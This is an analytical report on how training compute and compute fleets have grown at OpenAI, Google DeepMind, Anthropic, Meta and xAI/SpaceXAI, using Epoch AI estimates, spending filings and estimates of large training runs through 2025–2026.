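| OpenAI to Google DeepMind | 1.1 | 0.5 to 2.3 |

All three intervals include 1, so the fits give no good evidence that training compute grew faster at any one of these companies than at another. Large differences are still possible. OpenAI's annual growth factor could have been twice Google's or only half of it. A twofold difference sustained for five years would change their relative compute 32-fold.

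The different start dates also make the comparison harder. Epoch AI found that compute for the ten largest models of any kind grew 5.3x a year between 2010 and May 2024, but 4.2x a year after about 2018. Google's fit includes more than five years from the faster period before then, while OpenAI's includes only a few months.

Epoch AI also tested whether Google's trend changed in January 2018. A line with a bend at that date gave growth of 3.5x a year afterwards, and a line with a sudden jump gave 5.2x. Both fit the data better than a straight line by one statistical criterion. But the straight line was slightly better at predicting data left out of the fit, so Epoch AI kept its estimate of 4.9x. The choice matters because 3.5x and 5.2x would place Google on opposite sides of the trend for the field.

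The three companies' growth rates are closer together when measured over the same period. From the end of 2019 to mid-May 2024, the largest runs in the table above grew 4.1x a year at Google, 4.3x at OpenAI and 3.9x at Meta. However, because these rates compare only endpoints, they depend on the dates chosen. Meta's growth would be 2.5x a year if the period ended in December 2023, and 5.2x if it ended in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

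### Catch-up growth

How much catch-up growth adds to a developer's rate depends on the size of the initial gap and how long it takes to close. Suppose the largest runs grow by a factor f each year. If a developer starts with 1/k of their compute and draws level after T years, its own growth factor is:

g = f × k^(1/T)

If frontier training compute grows 4x a year (f = 4), a developer that starts 250-fold below the frontier and catches up in six years grows its compute 10x a year. After that, it can keep growing 10x a year only by getting further ahead of every other developer.

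Language models roughly followed this pattern, with growth in training compute slowing around mid-2020. A single line fitted to the ten largest from June 2017 to May 2024 gives growth of about 10x a year, but Epoch AI found that a line with a bend was the better model in 98% of bootstrap samples. Growth after the bend is estimated at 5.0x a year, with an interval from 3.1x to 7.3x. The date of the bend is less certain, with an interval from April 2019 to December 2021. A model that also allows a jump in compute gives later growth of 6.7x a year.

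OpenAI's GPT models show the same change more sharply. GPT-1, released in June 2018, used about 1/480 as much compute as the largest earlier run on Epoch AI's current list. Two years later, GPT-3 used 17,000 times as much as GPT-1, or growth of more than 130x a year, and was the largest run of any kind at the time. Growth from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 4.5x a year. The 10.9x rate for the main GPT models averages these two phases, so it is far below the first rate and more than twice the second.

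Epoch AI suggests a reason for the slower growth of the largest models after 2018. Early deep-learning experiments used little of the computing power available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, but it would also explain why catching up to the largest models is faster than extending the record.

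Catch-up growth may have raised Meta's fitted rate too, but if so, most of that growth probably came before 2020. At the end of 2019, the largest training run by any of the three companies had used about 5 times as much compute as Meta's largest. In May 2024, it was about 6 times as much.

### The effect of AlphaGo Zero

A single unusual model can greatly affect a trend, especially near the beginning or end of the period. The clearest examples are DeepMind's AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played the board game Go. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes them as the first models above 10²³ FLOP, with more than ten times the compute of any earlier model. No other model in that dataset reached a similar scale until 2020.

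Earlier estimates of growth differed widely, partly because of unusually large models such as AlphaGo Zero. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reviews these estimates. In a 2018 OpenAI study of 15 systems, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5x a year. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, and noted that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero made growth look fast in the first study because it came at the end of the period, and slow in Lyzhov's analysis because he used it as the starting point.

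Sevilla and colleagues assembled a larger dataset of 123 systems and separated the unusually large ones from the rest. Training compute doubled every 5.7 months (4.3x a year) for ordinary models and every 9.9 months (2.3x a year) for the large ones. The fit for large models included only 16 systems, so they cautioned that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for the largest models had grown 4.2x a year since 2018 if AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are excluded, and 3.3x if they are included. It preferred to exclude them because most of their compute went to simulating games, unlike that of later language models. This is reasonable for predicting language models, but less so for measuring how much compute DeepMind could put into one system, since the company used those chips regardless of what they were calculating.

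The estimate for AlphaGo Zero has also fallen. Epoch AI's current list puts it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the earlier figure. Leaving out the simulated games could explain the drop, but this is only a guess.

The revision also affects the comparison between companies. With the lower figure, Meta's RoBERTa nearly matched the largest earlier run on the list when it appeared in July 2019. Meta's smallest gap would then be far less than 6-fold, and the claim that Meta always trailed by a wide margin would be false for the late 2010s.

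### The trend of 4–5x a year

Epoch AI concluded that 4–5x a year best summarized recent growth in training compute. Compute for notable models had grown 4.1x a year since 2010, and several of its estimates for the largest models fell within or near the 4–5x range. The growth rate for the largest models depends little on how many are included. Between 2010 and May 2024, it was 5.2x to 5.4x a year for any cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20.

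As a check, Epoch AI projected forward from GPT-3 and compared the results with later models. GPT-4 fell between the projections for growth of 4x and 5x a year. So did Gemini Ultra, which Epoch AI estimates used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with projections of 4 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵. Projecting from Meena, a Google chatbot published in January 2020, at Google's fitted rate of 4.9x a year also gives about 5 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI found no decisive evidence that Gemini Ultra marked an acceleration at Google.

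These checks are weaker than real forecasts because the data used to estimate the trend included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Using only models published before June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for the largest ones. Projecting those rates forward from GPT-3 gives 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Gemini Ultra, a 15-fold difference. A forecaster in 2020 could have got the rough scale right, but would have had much less reason to settle on 4–5x a year.

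More recent estimates for the field are similar. Epoch AI's updated analysis of 428 notable models gives growth of 4.7x a year since 2010, with a 90% interval from 4.3x to 5.2x, although its headline figure is 4.4x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth for the most compute-intensive models at about 5x a year. If that rate continued until 2030, training runs could use roughly 3,000 times as much compute as they do now.

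Neither estimate separates the companies. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives newer growth rates by company, 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI, but these are for total compute spending, so they can't extend the training-run trends beyond 2024.

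## Compute fleets and compute spending from 2023 to 2026

The most recent comparison between developers covers all the compute each one can use, not single training runs. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 17 times as much as two years earlier. Anthropic had about 1.19 million, and its fleet probably grew faster than OpenAI's during 2025, from a smaller base. The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are too rough to show whether their fleets grew faster or slower than OpenAI's. Spending figures through the third quarter of 2026 also show faster growth at Anthropic.

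### From OpenAI's gigawatts to H100-equivalents

OpenAI is the only one of the five large US developers that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. In 2025 it reported 0.2 gigawatts (GW) of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and an expected 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into computing speed, Epoch AI has to work out which chips were drawing it.

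OpenAI used almost only Nvidia chips in this period, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new capacity each year had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales outside China. Epoch AI allows 1.5 to 6 months for installation. Because OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, older chips stay in the modelled fleet when new ones arrive.

The next step is to divide the power by the amount each chip needs. An H100 accounts for 1,275 watts of its server's power, and other computing equipment in the data centre adds about 14%, for a total of 1,453 watts. One megawatt can therefore run 688 H100s. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e.

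| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated fleet | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 917 |

Over the two years, OpenAI's power grew 3.1x a year and its computing speed 4.1x a year. Better chips account for the difference, about 1.33x a year. In 2025, OpenAI added 1.3 GW and about 1.36 million H100e, or about 1,040 H100e per megawatt. This ratio is between those of the H100 and the GB200 because Nvidia was selling both generations.

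Growth in any one year is less certain because OpenAI seems to have rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW. The 0.2 GW for 2023 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so the fleet could have grown anywhere from about 3x to 5x in 2024. Over two years, the same rounding error gives a narrower range of about 3.7x to 4.8x a year.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's gigawatt figures cover only computing equipment or include cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI puts a 90% probability on computing equipment alone. If the figures include overheads, the power reaching the chips was lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7. The estimated fleet would then be smaller at all three dates, but its growth would barely change if OpenAI used the same definition throughout.

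Epoch AI combines these uncertainties by simulation. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, recalculates the fleet's size, repeats this many times and reports the middle 90% of the results (*AI Chip Users*, 2026). For OpenAI at the end of 2025, the interval runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100e.

### Checking the result against cloud spending

OpenAI's cloud bill offers a separate way to estimate the fleet. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These are totals for whole years, while a fleet estimate needs the rate of spending on a particular day. If spending grew smoothly by a factor of g from one year to the next, the annual rate at the boundary between them is:

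rate at end of 2024 = 2024 spending × ln g / (1 − 1/g)

With g = 16.3 / 6.8 ≈ 2.4, this gives a rate of about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. Dividing each rate by the 8,760 hours in a year and by the hourly price of an H100e gives the size of the fleet.

Epoch AI ran its own version of this calculation with contemporary rental prices.

| Date | Power method | Spending method |
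|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.24 to 2.17 million) | 1.64 million (1.14 to 2.41 million) |

The two methods agree closely for 2025. Nvidia offers weaker support in its annual report, where it wrote that one "AI research and deployment company", which is how OpenAI describes itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud providers in the year to January 2026.

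For the end of 2024, the spending method gives a fleet about a third larger than the power method does, so it implies slower growth in 2025, at 3.2x instead of 4.5x. Epoch AI prefers the power method because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for those dates, while the spending method requires inferring both a daily rate and a price. That is a good reason to trust the power method more on the fleet's size, but OpenAI's growth in 2025 is still uncertain, even though the two methods agree closely for the end of that year.

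### The five developers compared

The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for all five developers, with 90% intervals in brackets. Growth is the ratio of the medians at the two dates. The range beside it combines the two intervals, assuming their errors are independent.

| Developer | End of 2024, H100e | End of 2025, H100e | Growth in 2025 | Approximate 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74M (1.25M–2.19M) | 4.5x | 3.0x–6.8x |
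| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58M (1.01M–2.55M) | 3.8x | 1.8x–8.6x |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19M (0.84M–1.72M) | 5.7x | 3.5x–9.6x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00M (0.61M–1.64M) | 4.0x | 1.8x–9.4x |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 0.64M (0.59M–0.79M) | 3.1x | 2.6x–4.1x |

Only OpenAI has a disclosed figure for the end of 2023, so growth in 2024 can't be compared in the same way.

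SpaceXAI has the narrowest intervals because most of its chips were at the two Colossus sites, which its parent company has described in detail. Epoch AI counts 554,000 H100e there at the end of 2025 and assigns a one-in-three chance that part of a further group of chips was already running. It adds a small amount for other sites and rented capacity. Epoch AI's first published estimate for SpaceXAI, in September 2026, was slightly lower, at 615,000.

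For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI starts with the parent company's chips and subtracts those not yet installed. It then multiplies the rest by the AI lab's share, which neither company discloses. For DeepMind, it estimates that Google owned 4.98 million H100e and had 3.42 million in operation, of which DeepMind used perhaps 46%.

The growth estimates for both labs depend heavily on these shares, and Epoch AI describes its figure for DeepMind's 2024 share as "a fairly unprincipled guess". Google's operating fleet grew about 3.6x in 2025, so most of DeepMind's 3.8x reflects the growth of Google as a whole. Meta's operating fleet grew about 3.1x, but the estimate for its AI lab is 4.0x because Epoch AI assumes that the lab's share rose from 45% to 52% and that Meta had begun to rent some extra capacity.

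Anthropic's figure for 2025 comes from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 GW. Roughly half of this probably powered Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 750 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 980 for the rest of the fleet. The average of about 865 gives 1.19 million H100e. Raising the assumed Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

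Chip counts at Amazon's data centres are consistent with this total. Epoch AI estimates that Project Rainier, an Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equal to 470,000 H100e. A site in Mississippi may have added another 200,000. Anthropic also rented large numbers of Google and Nvidia chips, so a total above one million is plausible even without OpenAI's memo.

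The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic differ in what they cover. Cloud companies sell access to both developers' models through their own services. Anthropic pays for the computing behind those sales, so its total includes that computing, which is roughly 10% of the total. Microsoft paid for the equivalent computing for OpenAI's models, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's figures probably exclude it. Including it could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%. With the full 25% increase, Anthropic's fleet would be 55% the size of OpenAI's instead of 68%.

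### Which rankings and growth rates the intervals support

OpenAI had the largest median compute estimate at the end of 2025. If the errors are independent and roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the chance that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind is only about 60%, compared with a little over 90% for Anthropic and about 95% for Meta's lab.

Epoch AI calls it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind OpenAI. The intervals alone don't quite justify that, since they overlap between 1.25 and 1.72 million H100e. But the ranking is more secure because OpenAI's bill was more than twice Anthropic's in 2025, and OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. SpaceXAI was probably fifth, and almost certainly behind Anthropic. Anthropic and Meta's lab could easily be in the reverse order.

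The developers' growth rates are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's growth factor in 2025 was 1.8 times SpaceXAI's, with a 90% interval from just above 1 to about 3.2, so Anthropic very likely grew faster. Its growth factor was 1.25 times OpenAI's, with an interval from about 0.7 to 2.4. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta include every other developer's median.

These intervals may be too wide where the same error affects both dates. If DeepMind's true share of Google's chips was higher than Epoch AI assumes in both years, for example, its growth would hardly change. For Anthropic, the larger problem is that the two estimates come from different methods. The 1.19 million H100e for 2025 comes from power, but nobody has published a power figure for 2024, so Epoch AI worked out the 209,000 H100e from cloud spending. It estimated that Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year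 at the end of 2024 and paying $1.95 per H100e-hour:

$3.58 billion / ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100e

Anthropic's growth between the two dates could therefore reflect the change of method. Applying the same mixture to OpenAI, with a spending-based estimate for 2024 and a power-based estimate for 2025, gives growth of 3.4x, compared with 4.5x when both estimates are based on power. The mixture lowers OpenAI's growth and widens the gap with Anthropic, so the change of method doesn't obviously explain why Anthropic's growth looks faster.

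Anthropic's accounts suggest that 5.7x may nevertheless be too high. Its spending on compute rose 3.6x between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. For its fleet to grow 5.7x over a similar period, the price it paid per H100e would have to fall by 37%. The two spending-based estimates for OpenAI imply a fall of about 26%, from roughly $2.30 an hour to $1.70. If Anthropic's price fell by the same percentage, its fleet grew about 4.8x. That is still slightly faster than the power-based estimate for OpenAI, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the medians.

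Both companies' compute probably also grew faster than the industry's. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2024 and 6.1 million a year later, which is growth of 4.2x. Even so, the five probably used less than half of the AI compute in operation.

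### Anthropic's spending since 2023

The spending data cover a longer period and are more recent. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also gives the growth rates already mentioned, 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. A November 2026 analysis there puts Anthropic's compute spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

The rate for Anthropic is easy to reproduce. Its expense in the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, or $39.6 billion at an annual rate. From the middle of 2023 to the middle of that quarter is about 3.1 years:

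(39.6 / 0.433)^(1/3.1) ≈ 4.3

Using the more exact interval of 3.125 years gives 4.2x a year. Growth hasn't slowed as spending has risen from its small 2023 base. Spending grew 4.1x a year between 2023 and 2025, and about 4.5x a year from then until the third quarter of 2026.

Most earlier figures for Anthropic came from press reports, including the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI used for 2025. Better figures became available on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. According to Inc. Russia, citing Reuters, an earlier draft of the S-1 had put compute and infrastructure expenses for 2025 at $7.33 billion, which is about 8% above the press estimate.

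Anthropic's S-1 gives $8.945 billion for the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The third-quarter figure comes from an amended filing in early November, covered in The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026). The two figures total about $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year.

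Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) also reports a figure of $14.4 billion, but this is the increase in expenses from the first nine months of 2025, not the total. The article gives the growth rate as 329%, so expenses were about $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 and $18.8 billion in the same months of 2026.

The filings also contain enough ratios to calculate compute spending for each quarter. According to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026), Anthropic's compute costs in the first quarter of 2025 were 251% of its $376 million in revenue, which works out to $0.94 billion. Subtracting that from the half-year total of $2.33 billion leaves $1.39 billion for the second quarter.

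| Quarter | Compute and infrastructure expenses | Multiple of the same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.94 billion | – |
| Q2 2025 | $1.39 billion | – |
| Q3 2025 | $2.05 billion | – |
| Q4 2025 | $2.95 billion | – |
| Q1 2026 | $3.4 billion | 3.6x |
| Q2 2026 | $5.5 billion | 4.0x |
| Q3 2026 | $9.9 billion | 4.8x |

The fourth-quarter figure is the least direct because it is the draft prospectus's annual total minus the first nine months. The reconstruction shows the same fourfold growth as one independent source, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), which reports that compute costs rose 300% in the second quarter of 2026.

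Spending growth accelerated throughout 2026, but higher prices caused part of the rise. Anthropic told investors that $5 billion of its third-quarter capacity was under short-term agreements and cost significantly more than capacity under multi-year agreements. The remaining $4.9 billion was less than its total second-quarter bill, although that bill may also have included some short-term capacity.

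### OpenAI's spending and the other developers

The record for OpenAI is shorter and less reliable. Its reported cloud spending grew 2.4x in 2025, to $16.3 billion. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about 3.1x as much. Growth over the two years would average 2.7x a year, close to Epoch AI's rounded rate of 3x, but the 2026 figure is planned spending.

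OpenAI has not published a filing like Anthropic's. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts that show OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion in 2025, with close to half paid to Microsoft. This is compatible with a compute bill of about $16 billion but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI has other suppliers and the payments to Microsoft may cover more than computing.

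On these figures, Anthropic's spending was about 37% of OpenAI's in 2024 and 45% in 2025. If Anthropic spends only as much in the fourth quarter of 2026 as it did in the third, its total for the year will be about $28.7 billion, or 57% of what OpenAI planned to spend. Anthropic's spending is growing faster in percentage terms, although OpenAI's is still growing by more dollars each year.

No comparable series exists for Google DeepMind, Meta's lab or SpaceXAI. A developer that rents chips records the rent as an expense when it uses them, while an owner pays for the chips up front and spreads the cost over several years as depreciation. SpaceX's depreciation expense for its AI chips rose by $1.67 billion in 2025, but that can't be compared directly with a year's rent.

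A cost category that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports, consisting mainly of shared AI research and development, grew from $9.2 billion in 2023 to $10.5 billion in 2024 and $16.8 billion in 2025. The category also includes staff, legal and philanthropic costs, and Epoch AI treats it as only weak evidence about DeepMind's compute. Its 1.6x growth in 2025 doesn't contradict an estimate that DeepMind's fleet grew 3.8x, because much of the money may have been spent on things other than chips.

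### Why Anthropic looks like 42% or 75% of OpenAI

Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but its compute fleet, measured by power, was about 75% the size of OpenAI's at the end of the year. Epoch AI published its estimates before the S-1 was available to help explain the gap.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 spending, press reports | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 42% |
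| 2025 spending, with Anthropic's own figure | $7.33 billion | $16.3 billion | 45% |
| Spending in the fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.95 billion | about $5.5 billion | 54% |
| Computing power at the end of 2025 | 1.19 million H100e | 1.74 million H100e | 68% |
| Electrical power at the end of 2025 | 1.4 GW | 1.9 GW | 74% |

Timing accounts for part of the gap, because a year's spending reflects the average fleet during the year, while the power figures describe the fleet on the last day of the year. Anthropic's compute spending roughly tripled between the first and fourth quarters, so its annual total understates how much it was using by December. OpenAI's fourth-quarter figure in the table assumes smooth growth. If OpenAI's spending was also concentrated late in the year, Anthropic's share would be somewhat below 54%.

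The price of computing probably explains much of the rest. Anthropic would have to pay about 27% less per gigawatt than OpenAI to get 74% of its power with 54% of its spending. This is plausible because Anthropic uses many Trainium chips and TPUs, while OpenAI relied on more expensive Nvidia hardware. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that Google's TPUv7 costs 44% less per chip-hour than a GB200 with similar theoretical speed, but this estimate covers the cost of running the chips, not the price Anthropic pays to rent them.

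Anthropic's chips also do less computing per watt than OpenAI's, so its share is 68% in H100e compared with 74% in gigawatts. Measuring in H100e therefore brings the fleet comparison a little closer to the spending comparison.

The power estimate may be wrong. It is OpenAI's figure for a competitor, and OpenAI had a reason to make that competitor look small, since it was promoting its lead in compute to investors, as Kim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. If OpenAI understated Anthropic's capacity, the mismatch with spending would be even larger, but if it overstated that capacity, the mismatch could disappear. Epoch AI's interval for Anthropic's power extends down to 1.0 GW, or 53% of OpenAI's, which would match the fourth-quarter spending ratio without any difference in price.

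The 42% is therefore a poor guide to the relative size of the two fleets at the end of 2025. The best estimate of that ratio, measured by computing power, is about two-thirds, but anything from about half to three-quarters fits the evidence reasonably well.

### Spending and capacity in 2026

Rental prices rose in 2026, so growth in spending became a less reliable guide to growth in compute. Short-term prices have risen more than 40% since February, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*. In one large contract, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips, or about 280,000 H100e if they are Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That would come to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, compared with the $1.20 to $1.50 that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's long contracts at 2025 prices.

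Anthropic's spending also grew faster than its known compute capacity in the first half of 2026. In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Project Rainier gained about 200,000 H100e over the same six months. Colossus 1 and the Rainier expansion together add about 40% to the fleet Anthropic had at the end of 2025, not counting Colossus 2 or any other new capacity. Its quarterly expenses rose by almost 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. The list of additions is incomplete, so it doesn't show how fast the whole fleet grew, but at least some of the extra spending went on higher prices.

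In May 2026, Epoch AI cited third-party forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5–6 GW of capacity by December. OpenAI's power capacity would grow 2.6x to 3.2x and Anthropic's 3.6x to 4.3x, and their computing speed would grow even faster as they added newer chips. If the forecasts are right, Anthropic will have nearly or completely caught up with OpenAI in power within a year.

SpaceXAI's position changed in the opposite direction because its parent company, SpaceX, began supplying compute to its competitors. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at the two Colossus sites by mid-2026, more than double the amount at the end of 2025. After the rental to Anthropic, about 1.1 million remained for SpaceXAI, and Google was contracted to take another 280,000 from October.

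## The largest training runs since GPT-4

Grok-4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run with a published estimate. Epoch AI puts the run at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 24 times GPT-4's compute. Record training compute therefore grew about 3.9x a year over the 28 months between the two models, and xAI accounted for most of that growth. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. There appears to be no published FLOP estimate for any leading American model of 2026.

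### Estimates by developer

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP and are shown with the list's precision grades. The entries for GPT-5 and Grok-4 come from separate Epoch AI analyses.

| Developer | Model | Released | FLOP | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Chips and training time |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
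| OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | No figure | – | Probably below GPT-4.5 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores and hardware |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Above 10²⁵ | Speculative | Performance and Google's supply of chips |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Parameters and tokens |
| Meta | Llama 4 Behemoth | Still in training in 2025 | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | High-precision, preliminary | Parameters and tokens |
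| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | Benchmark scores |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| xAI | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | Training time, hardware and xAI's statements |
| xAI | Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | Training time, hardware and xAI's statements |
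| xAI | Grok-4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ | Not graded | Scaled up from Grok-3 |

Epoch AI has no numerical estimate for any Google model after Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in February 2024 and used about a third as much compute as Gemini Ultra. Gemini 2.5 Pro probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but that threshold is only a fifth of the estimate for Gemini Ultra, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could have used less compute than Gemini Ultra or many times more. Meta's Behemoth would have used only 1.4 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B.

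The compute used in Anthropic's largest training run seems to have grown about ninefold between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4, in under 15 months, or 6.3x a year. But Epoch AI estimated Opus 4's compute indirectly, by assuming that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about as much compute as GPT-4 and that Opus 4, a larger model, took more. Its probable range for Opus 4 is 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That range alone would allow growth of 2.5x to 8x a year, and uncertainty about Claude 3 Opus's compute widens this further.

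### How much compute GPT-4.5 used

The table's figure for GPT-4.5 is probably too low. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days to train the model, probably starting in May 2024. Epoch AI based this analysis on the hardware because it had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP. The chip count relies partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona.

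The geometric middle of those two ranges is about 63,000 chips for 122 days, or 185 million chip-hours. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilization, that gives:

(185 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds per hour) × (989 × 10¹² FLOP per second) × 0.4 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is four times the estimate from benchmark scores. Even the low ends of both ranges give 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the high ends give 5.6 × 10²⁶.

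OpenAI's own account fits the larger figure better. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said the team was "aiming for another 10x jump", as quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes. Ten times GPT-4's training compute would be 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Tootoonchian also said no single cluster had enough chips available, so OpenAI had to train the model across several.

A benchmark-based estimate of training compute is also too low for any model that performs worse than usual for its compute. Critics said this of GPT-4.5, so its scores can't establish how much compute OpenAI used to train it. If the tenfold figure is right, the compute of OpenAI's largest run grew about 3.2x a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, whereas the figure in the table implies only 1.8x.

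### Why GPT-5 used less

Each earlier whole-number version of GPT took roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5 did not follow this pattern. The fullest explanation is Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which describes a smaller run for GPT-5 as "very likely" but gives no FLOP figure for the model.

Until 2024, developers typically gave pre-training about 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, new reinforcement learning methods produced the first reasoning models. With these methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. When post-training is 1% of the total, tripling it raises the total training cost by about 2%, while tripling pre-training nearly triples the total cost.

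Epoch AI estimates that the new methods allowed a developer to cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, pre-training spending falls from $200 million to $20 million, while post-training spending stays at $2 million. The tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks. The dollar amounts are illustrative. At about $2.10 per chip-hour, the hardware estimate above implies that GPT-4.5 cost closer to $390 million.

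OpenAI could make a better model with less compute by using new post-training methods, but it didn't apply them to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI attributes that choice mainly to a lack of time. Reinforcement learning is slower and more expensive on a large model. The methods were new and needed many experiments, and OpenAI also had to collect suitable tasks and data. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 since late 2023. Starting a bigger pre-training run and then post-training the result would have taken many more months.

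A smaller model also costs less to serve to customers. Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have cut that cost by distilling a large model into a smaller one.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the change in method. According to *GPT 5*, a page that collects statements about the model, he said in February 2025 that GPT-4.5 would be the company's last model without built-in step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 would combine the GPT series with the reasoning models, including o3, and set its own reasoning time. He described GPT-3 and GPT-4 as products of pre-training, and said that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would use reinforcement learning. His statements support Epoch AI's explanation about post-training, but not its inference about the size of the run.

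The comparison covers only the final run and excludes any compute used to generate synthetic data for GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, because OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### How xAI reached the top

xAI went from its founding to the largest known training run in about two years, as TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025) points out. Grok-2 took about 1.4 times as much compute as GPT-4. Six months later, Grok-3 took 15 times as much as Grok-2. This was catch-up growth of the most extreme kind, and it ended when xAI reached the front. The estimate for Grok-4 is only about 9% above the one for Grok-3.

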